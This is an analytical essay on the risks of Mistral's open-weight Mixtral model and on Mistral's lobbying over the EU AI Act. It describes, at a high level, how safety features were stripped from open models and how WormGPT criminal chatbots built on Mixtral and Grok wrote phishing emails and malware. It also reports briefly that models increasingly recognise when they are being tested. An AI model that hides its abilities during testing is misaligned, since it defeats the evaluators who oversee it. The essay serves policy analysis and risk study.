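Four days before Mixtral came out, David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, named Mistral among the companies whose releases put the public at risk (*How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, Harris, 2023). He argues that a company running a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, close accounts, cap how much one person generates and fix weaknesses as they come to light. It has none of these powers over a copy on someone else's computer, and this is the same property of open weights that Stock presents as a selling point. Harris calls such a release "an irreversible imposition of risk upon society" because the company cannot recall the model if it later discovers that it is dangerous.

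Harris also argues that safeguards in open weights do not last. Meta published Llama 2 with safety features and a 27-page guide to responsible use, and others soon published Llama 2 Uncensored. One of Harris's students installed it on a laptop in 15 minutes and got "compelling, if not fully coherent" answers about bombs and mass killing.

This example weakens the narrower complaint that Mistral should have added safeguards to Mixtral. Determined users would have removed them, as they did with Llama 2. Safeguards would still have affected people who use a model as released, and someone in despair who asks a chatbot about suicide is unlikely to look for an altered version first. Harris concludes that if a developer cannot make its safeguards last, it should not release the weights.

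On this view, safeguards have to come before release, while the developer still has the only copy. Harris wanted developers to test their models, bring in independent testers and be legally liable for misuse they could reasonably have foreseen. He also wanted regulators to have the power to block a release. The stricter rules would apply to models above any one of several thresholds. Mixtral was well above the threshold of ten billion parameters. It was far below another threshold, $10^{26}$ operations of training computation. With 12.9 billion active parameters, it would have needed about 1,300 trillion training tokens to reach that level, far more text than anyone was using. Whether a regulation covered Mixtral could therefore depend on which threshold its supporters chose.

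Harris did not want one company to control access to AI, and would have allowed developers to release any model they could show to be safe from harmful repurposing. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues were more favourable to openness in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They judged that open release had been a net benefit so far, but that the risks might outweigh the benefits for some highly capable models in the near future. Mixtral, which was about level with GPT-3.5, does not obviously belong in that group.

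Lambert, who generally welcomed the release, separately objected to Mistral posting a torrent without official code. People spent the weekend sharing copies of the model and experimental code, and ran them with a setting that lets downloaded code execute on the user's machine. An attacker could have hidden something harmful in those downloads, though Lambert reported no such attack and admitted to not knowing much about torrent security. Anyone who used the magnet link from Mistral's own account would still have got the real weights, so the danger was in the re-uploads and improvised code. This problem is easy to avoid, and Mistral put the weights of Large 4 on Hugging Face in 2026.

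### How far a model resembles a programming language

Mensch is right that the developer of a general tool cannot foresee every use of it, and that much of the harm happens later, at points where other people can stop it. A phishing email still has to get past the recipient's spam filter, whether a person or a model wrote it.

The comparison with C is weaker when it comes to the source of harmful content. A C compiler only translates code into something a computer can run, so someone who wants to write malware in C has to know how malware works. Mixtral can supply some of that knowledge, or write a phishing email outright, for a person who could not have done it alone. Mistral also had more influence over Mixtral's output than the designers of C had over the programs written in it, since the company chose the training text and trained the instruct model to comply with requests.

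Metasploit is a closer parallel. It is a free toolkit for breaking into computer systems, which security staff use to test their own defences and criminals use too. It supplies harmful content, yet it is widely available. So showing that a model provides such content itself does not show that releasing it was wrong. But the developer then has to argue from benefits and harms, and cannot dismiss the question by pointing to C.

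Another gap in Mensch's division of responsibility is that it assumes a responsible company stands between the model and the user. When a criminal downloads the weights, the criminal is the application maker, and nobody is left to add guardrails. Kapoor and colleagues note that there are no established norms for dividing responsibility between the developer and the user of an open model. They ask developers to state which precautions they have taken and which they leave to others. In its announcement, Mistral said what it left to others but little about the precautions it had taken.

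Defenders of open models often say that any harmful information the models provide is already on the web. 404 Media accepted this, but pointed out that a Google search for how to kill one's wife showed a domestic violence hotline first, while Mistral 7B suggested methods.

### Marginal risk

Whether the release did harm depends mostly on its marginal risk, the harm it added beyond what people could already do with other tools. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing this. Here they are for one plausible misuse of Mixtral:

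| Step | Phishing emails written with Mixtral |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Criminals generate convincing emails that trick people into giving up passwords |
| Existing risk | People already wrote such emails, and other chatbots could help them |
| Existing defences | Email filters, which can catch messages by people and by machines |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Any increase in successful phishing that would not have happened without Mixtral |
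| Ease of new defences | Better filters, including ones that use language models |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Whether filters keep up, and what the criminals would have used instead |

Studies usually lack the evidence described in the fourth row. Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Those six may still be correct, but on their own they do not show that open models increased the risk.

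The results also vary by type of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier to produce and there was little anyone could do to stop it. Mixtral produces only text, so that finding does not apply to it. For biological weapons, they cite two studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to the necessary information compared with the internet.

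How much risk Mixtral added depends on what it is compared with. Open chat models nearly as good as Mixtral, such as Tulu, already existed in December 2023, as did an uncensored Llama 2. Compared with those, Mixtral probably added little risk, apart from being cheaper to run at scale. The risk would look larger compared with a world in which no company had released a capable open model. Each release in a long series could add only a little risk, yet the total could be serious. Mistral could fairly reply that it controlled only its own releases, and that holding back Mixtral alone would have changed little.

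Even a good estimate of marginal risk would not settle the dispute. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### Two chatbots called WormGPT

The best-known evidence of criminals using Mixtral comes from *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), published by the network security company Cato Networks. The original WormGPT, a chatbot for cybercriminals, appeared in June 2023 and shut down that August. It ran on GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and cost €60 to €100 a month. Others then took over the name. The report describes two newer versions, advertised on a criminal forum in October 2024 and February 2025. Both wrote phishing emails and password-stealing code when Cato prompted them.

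Simonovich traced the February chatbot to Grok, which the seller accessed through xAI's paid interface. The October one appeared to run on Mixtral. Its hidden instructions mentioned Mixtral by name, and it described itself as using two experts per token and eight key-value heads (part of the attention mechanism). A chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence, but the instructions are stronger evidence. Both numbers also fit the larger Mixtral 8x22B, so the model may not have been Mixtral 8x7B. It is also unclear whether the seller ran downloaded weights or rented the model from a hosting company.

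The two versions show that criminals build on both open and closed models. xAI could cut off the seller's account, but only if it noticed the abuse, and the Grok version was still working when Cato tested it. Mistral had no way to disable a downloaded copy. Neither company answered CyberScoop's questions for *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*.

The amount of harm the chatbots added is unknown. The Mixtral version's channel on the messaging app Telegram had about 7,500 members, but that figure doesn't measure paying customers or victims. If Mixtral had not existed, the seller could have used another open model, or Grok. CyberScoop also noted that US intelligence agencies, OpenAI and Google had said such tools had not yet made a major difference to hacking groups linked to Russia, China and Iran.

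The OECD's *Mainstream AI Models Hijacked for Cybercrime via WormGPT Variants* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the case as one where harm had already occurred. But an AI system wrote that assessment from news stories about the chatbots, many of which reported Cato's own findings. The entry does not identify any victims or estimate any losses.

### From Mixtral to the attacks of 2026

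The evidence of harm from AI-assisted hacking is much stronger now. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that such attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers use software that lets an AI agent search for a way into a system and exploit it. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) quotes the agency as saying that they combine this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models. As with the two WormGPTs, both routes are in use, and the agency did not say how much each contributes.

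According to the agency, the weaknesses under attack are old, and the tools give a typical attacker no new capability. The tools are faster, cheaper and more thorough than people, but ordinary good security would prevent nearly everything the agency has seen. A tool that does nothing new can still pose a large marginal risk if it makes an old attack cheap enough to try on everyone.

It also casts doubt on the earlier finding about software vulnerabilities. Kapoor and colleagues judged that risk low in 2024, but one of their stated assumptions was that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. David Chismon, who co-wrote the British warning, now expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term.

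The latest International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, came out in February 2026. It finds misuse harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. An update to the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), put open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so a closed model's dangerous abilities may soon be available without the company's controls. Meanwhile, testing before release, which Harris wanted, has become less dependable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models more often recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

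None of this shows that releasing Mixtral was harmful. The British warning is about agents that can work through an attack step by step, whereas Mixtral failed at nearly every WebArena task. It could write a phishing email but could hardly have run one of these attacks. Because Mixtral was so limited, the lack of any known disaster involving it is weak evidence that a far stronger model would be safe to release today.

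Researchers could still test how much risk the 2023 release added, because the weights remain available. They could give inexperienced people a harmless version of a criminal task, such as writing phishing emails for a simulated company. Some would use Mixtral, some an open model from before December 2023, some GPT-3.5 or a similar closed model, and some only a search engine. If the Mixtral group did no better than the others, the release probably added little risk of that kind. Another group could use a version of Mixtral trained to refuse harmful requests, which would show how many people safeguards stop when nobody has removed them.

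Such an experiment would measure what Mixtral made possible, but not what criminals did with it. To find that out, investigators would need records from seized servers or hosting companies showing which models criminals used, when they switched to Mixtral, and whether their attacks then became more frequent or more successful. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework (2026)* notes that most evaluations of open models still do not systematically compare them with existing tools. It adds that even a careful comparison at release cannot establish how much harm will follow, because people can keep modifying the model.

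## Mistral's lobbying on the EU AI Act and what the law became

While Mistral was finishing Mixtral, EU lawmakers were deciding whether the AI Act should place duties on companies that develop models or only on those that turn models into products. Mistral wanted the second option. The final Act does place duties on developers, but they are light for a model like Mixtral. Mistral clearly had access to the people who shaped this outcome, but how far it changed their minds is much harder to show.

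### The negotiations

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for companies that develop foundation models, which the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council, which represents the EU's governments, in trilogues, closed negotiations that also include the Commission. Spain, which chaired the Council, proposed a tiered system with stricter rules for the models with the greatest impact.

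At a technical meeting on 10 November, France, Germany and other large countries asked to withdraw the proposed approach to foundation models, and Parliament's representatives walked out, according to IAPP (2023), an association of privacy professionals. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of Parliament Axel Voss, told IAPP that when he left the room he would have given the Act at most a 10% chance of passing in time. Five days later he put the chance at about 50%.

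France, Germany and Italy set out their alternative in a joint paper on 18 November. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* describes a code of conduct under which developers would publish technical data sheets about their models, along with the results of bias studies and the intended uses. Sanctions could follow only after repeated breaches. Voss rejected the proposal. In a post quoted in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023), he argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which Parliament wanted in the law anyway.

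Another meeting on 27 November made no progress. Parliament was willing to accept a code of conduct if the law also imposed some basic duties, and set binding rules on testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact for models that posed systemic risks. According to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, the Spanish presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct.

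The final trilogue began on 6 December and ran for 22 hours before the negotiators stopped to sleep. By then they had provisional terms for general-purpose models, and the main remaining dispute was over police use of AI. They resumed on the morning of 8 December and reached a deal that night.

Mistral posted the magnet link to Mixtral on the same Friday, but there is no evidence that it chose the date because of the talks. Planning this would have been hard because the trilogue was scheduled for 6 December and the Friday session was announced only on Thursday morning. The release also came too late to influence the provisional terms on models.

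### Rules for products or rules for models

Mistral argued that the danger of a model depends on what people use it for. The same model can suggest names for a cat or screen job applicants, and only the second use calls for strict rules. A law on screening software would protect applicants whichever model the software ran on. This argument applies Mensch's comparison between models and programming languages to regulation. The three governments' paper also located the risk in applications rather than in the technology.

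Rules for models would also have required tests that hardly anyone knew how to standardise. In July 2025, the European Commission acknowledged in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* that outside evaluators were still developing their methods and might at first use inconsistent ones.

The rules could also have burdened small companies more than large ones. Mistral had 22 employees, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. If documentation and testing had taken five people full-time, that would have been almost a quarter of Mistral's staff but a negligible share of Google's. A law written with American companies in mind could thus have protected them from a European competitor.

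The opposing case is that a company building a product often can't fix a fault inside the model. It can filter the model's inputs and outputs, but it did not choose the training data and usually can't afford to train the model again. This is less true of Mixtral than of a closed model, since anyone can train Mixtral further, but every company that builds on it still has to find and correct the same fault separately. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker argues in *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that it is far cheaper to fix a problem once at the source than a thousand times in deployment.

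Hacker also disputes that compliance would be a heavy burden, citing a study that put it at roughly 1% of development costs for models trained with about $10^{24}$ operations. This is a good argument for models of that size but a weaker one for smaller models. If compliance costs the same for a model trained with a tenth of the computation, and other costs fall in proportion, compliance rises to about 10% of development costs.

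Tiered rules deal with much of this problem by reserving the expensive duties for the most powerful models, whose developers already spend so much on training that the tests add little to their costs. A small company with a modest model only has to do some paperwork. The threshold is hard to set, because one based on training computation misses small models that are unusually good for their size.

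Hacker presented Mixtral as an example of this trend and wanted safety testing for every foundation model. He also proposed banning fully open releases of models above a certain threshold, such as $10^{23}$ training operations or performance equal to GPT-3.5, until developers knew how to build in lasting safeguards. Users would instead access such models through a hosted service. Under the GPT-3.5 threshold, Mistral probably could not have released Mixtral's weights.

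### How much Mistral changed

Cédric O is central to the claim that Mistral weakened the Act. He was France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022, then co-founded Mistral and led its lobbying. Meyer describes him as a close ally of President Emmanuel Macron. As a minister, O said "we need more regulation", even if that left the EU with a different framework from the United States. In 2023 he helped start an open letter in which about 150 European companies argued that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

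Corporate Europe Observatory adds that France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies. The group also says his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million. It mentions criticism from French senators, but no ruling that O broke the conditions.

The group also lists Mistral's contacts. Just over two months after the company was founded, its representatives met Roberto Viola, who headed the Commission department responsible for digital policy. Mensch and O both sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI, alongside members from Meta and Google. Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, also attended a dinner with Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, later wrote that he had said something one week and seen an announcement based on it from the highest level of the state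 the next week.

Polu's remark is the most direct evidence of influence, but it is about his own advice, and the quoted part does not identify the announcement. The other contacts show that Mistral could put its case to the right people, but not that France would have taken a different position without Mistral's lobbying. The French government wanted a national AI industry, so it had its own reasons to resist the rules and may have listened to Mistral because it already agreed.

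Mistral was also far from the only company lobbying. In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and it argued in its lobbying papers for regulating applications rather than models. The heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft also travelled to Europe to meet policymakers. Even if Mistral decided France's position, that would not explain Germany's or Italy's.

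The three governments did not get what they had asked for in November either. They wanted a code of conduct instead of rules in the Act, and got binding rules with fines. Corporate Europe Observatory says that most of the binding duties Parliament had proposed, such as checks on fundamental rights, disappeared and that only transparency rules remained for most models. However, the two-tier structure resembles the Spanish proposal that France and Germany had tried to withdraw. The governments' opposition in November may have made the duties lighter, but it did not keep models out of the law.

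Mensch later told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us". He might well have said the same even if Mistral's lobbying had made no difference, since the strict tier covered very few models at the time. Corporate Europe Observatory counted only GPT-4, while Hacker thought Gemini and one or two others might qualify. Mistral had no model close to that size.

French government papers from before and after the meetings with Mistral would be better evidence than the guest lists or Mensch's remark. If officials had supported the Spanish approach until Mistral objected, and then adopted its arguments, the case for influence would be strong.

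### The Microsoft partnership

In February 2024, Mistral and Microsoft announced a partnership in which Microsoft would invest €15 million and Mistral would train and distribute models on Microsoft's servers. This looked bad for a company that had asked for lighter rules in the name of European independence, especially because the two companies had already been negotiating while Mistral lobbied, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*.

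The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the Microsoft deal was already being prepared during the AI Act talks. He said many people involved had noticed that the large American companies lobbied less towards the end, when Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying, and the Commission said it would look at the partnership under competition law.

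There is little evidence that Mistral was a front for Microsoft. Mistral had obvious reasons of its own to want lighter rules. Microsoft's investment was also small, equal to about 4% of the €385 million that Mistral had raised in December. If Microsoft saw that a French start-up was making the same argument more persuasively, it had good reason to step back without any agreement between them. To show that Mistral was a front, investigators would need evidence that Microsoft directed or rewarded its lobbying.

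The overlap still matters because ministers who believed they were protecting a European alternative to American technology companies would have wanted to know that Mistral was negotiating with one of those companies.

### What the law requires

The Act sets four main duties for providers of general-purpose models, according to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. A provider is normally the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers of open-source models are exempt from two of these duties, unless the models pose a systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties, whether or not the models are open.

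| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

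To qualify for the exemption, a model needs a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Its weights must be public, as must information about its architecture and use. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use or require extra permission above a certain number of users. The provider may sell optional services, as long as people can get the model without paying.

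Mixtral appears to meet these conditions. Its Apache 2.0 licence has no such restrictions, and nobody had to buy Mistral's hosted version.

Developers of exempt open models must still publish a summary of their training data, the information Mistral has guarded most closely. The Commission reasons that releasing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal much about the data or show how the developer respected copyright. Mensch had said that the Act should not force him to disclose trade secrets, so the dispute may now be about how detailed the summary has to be.

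According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that make it a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. A provider can contest this with evidence that its model is less capable than presumed. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

### Where Mixtral falls

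For dense models, the Commission's guidelines estimate training computation as six times the total parameters times the training tokens. For Mixtral, the 12.9 billion active parameters are the better choice. The number of tokens $D$ needed to reach $10^{25}$ operations is then

$$D = \frac{10^{25}}{6 \times 12.9 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.29 \times 10^{14},$$

or 129 trillion tokens.

Mistral never published the real number, but it was almost certainly far lower. The highest training token count among the Commission's examples was 36 trillion, for a model it examined in 2025. Trained on that many tokens, Mixtral would have reached $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just over a quarter of the threshold.

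If Mixtral began as copies of Mistral 7B, as the comparison of their weights suggests, the smaller model's training also counts, because the guidelines include computation spent on weights that a developer reuses. Another 36 trillion tokens for Mistral 7B would add $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The total would still be less than half of the $10^{25}$ threshold, so it is safe to conclude that Mixtral falls below the presumption of systemic risk.

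The guidelines set a much lower threshold for general-purpose models, treating a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations. Mixtral would reach that with 1.29 trillion training tokens. It likely reached the threshold, but this is less certain, and reusing Mistral 7B complicates the estimate.

Suppose Mistral trained the 7B model on two trillion tokens, which takes $8.7 \times 10^{22}$ operations, and then used half as many again to turn it into Mixtral. The second stage's $4.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations would be below the threshold, but the total of $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ would be above it. The guidelines are clear that earlier training counts towards the systemic-risk test, but less clear about whether it counts towards this threshold.

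Mixtral very probably counts as a general-purpose model even if it falls below the $10^{23}$ figure, which is only indicative. A model below that figure can still count if it competently performs a wide range of tasks, and Mixtral could write code, answer questions about law and translate into French.

Mistral's newest model, Mistral Large 4, is a closer case. It has 49 billion active parameters and would cross $10^{25}$ operations if trained on about 34 trillion tokens, slightly fewer than the 36 trillion in the Commission's example. Mistral would then have to notify the Commission and, unless it successfully contested the classification, take on all the duties for systemic-risk models, even though the weights are open.

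### The rules in December 2026

By March 2025 Mensch had largely accepted the law. He still thought the Act premature and too focused on technology, but he called it "in a workable state" and said it was not Europe's biggest problem (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*). He was more worried about Europe's fragmented market and whether its companies were ambitious enough in adopting AI.

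The Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Mistral was among the first 26 companies to sign it, while Meta refused (Kroet, 2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Mistral as a full signatory. Signing is voluntary. The code gives companies a way to show that they comply with rules in the law, whereas the one that France, Germany and Italy had wanted would have replaced those rules. The published code's chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

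The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. EU rules from 2026 specify how the Commission gets access to the models it evaluates.

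These powers have practical limits. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Withdrawing an open model from the market also would not delete copies people had already downloaded.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to give companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. The law firm Steptoe (2026) points out that the amendments do not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models. They also did not change the open-source exemption or the $10^{25}$ threshold. However, they strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the office now has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for products that a company builds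 on its own general-purpose model, and can inspect the company's premises. A chatbot that Mistral builds on a Mistral model would normally fall under this rule.

Mistral has until 2 August 2027 to bring Mixtral into compliance, because *Article 111* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets that later deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. The article makes no exception for models that a company has since retired from its own service, so Mistral probably still has to provide a copyright policy and a training summary for Mixtral.

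The Commission does not expect companies to retrain old models where they cannot undo past actions. Companies may also leave gaps in the summary of training data if the information is missing or would be disproportionately hard to recover, but they must disclose and justify those gaps. Mistral may therefore have to publish its first real account of Mixtral's training data by August 2027, more than three and a half years after it released the model.
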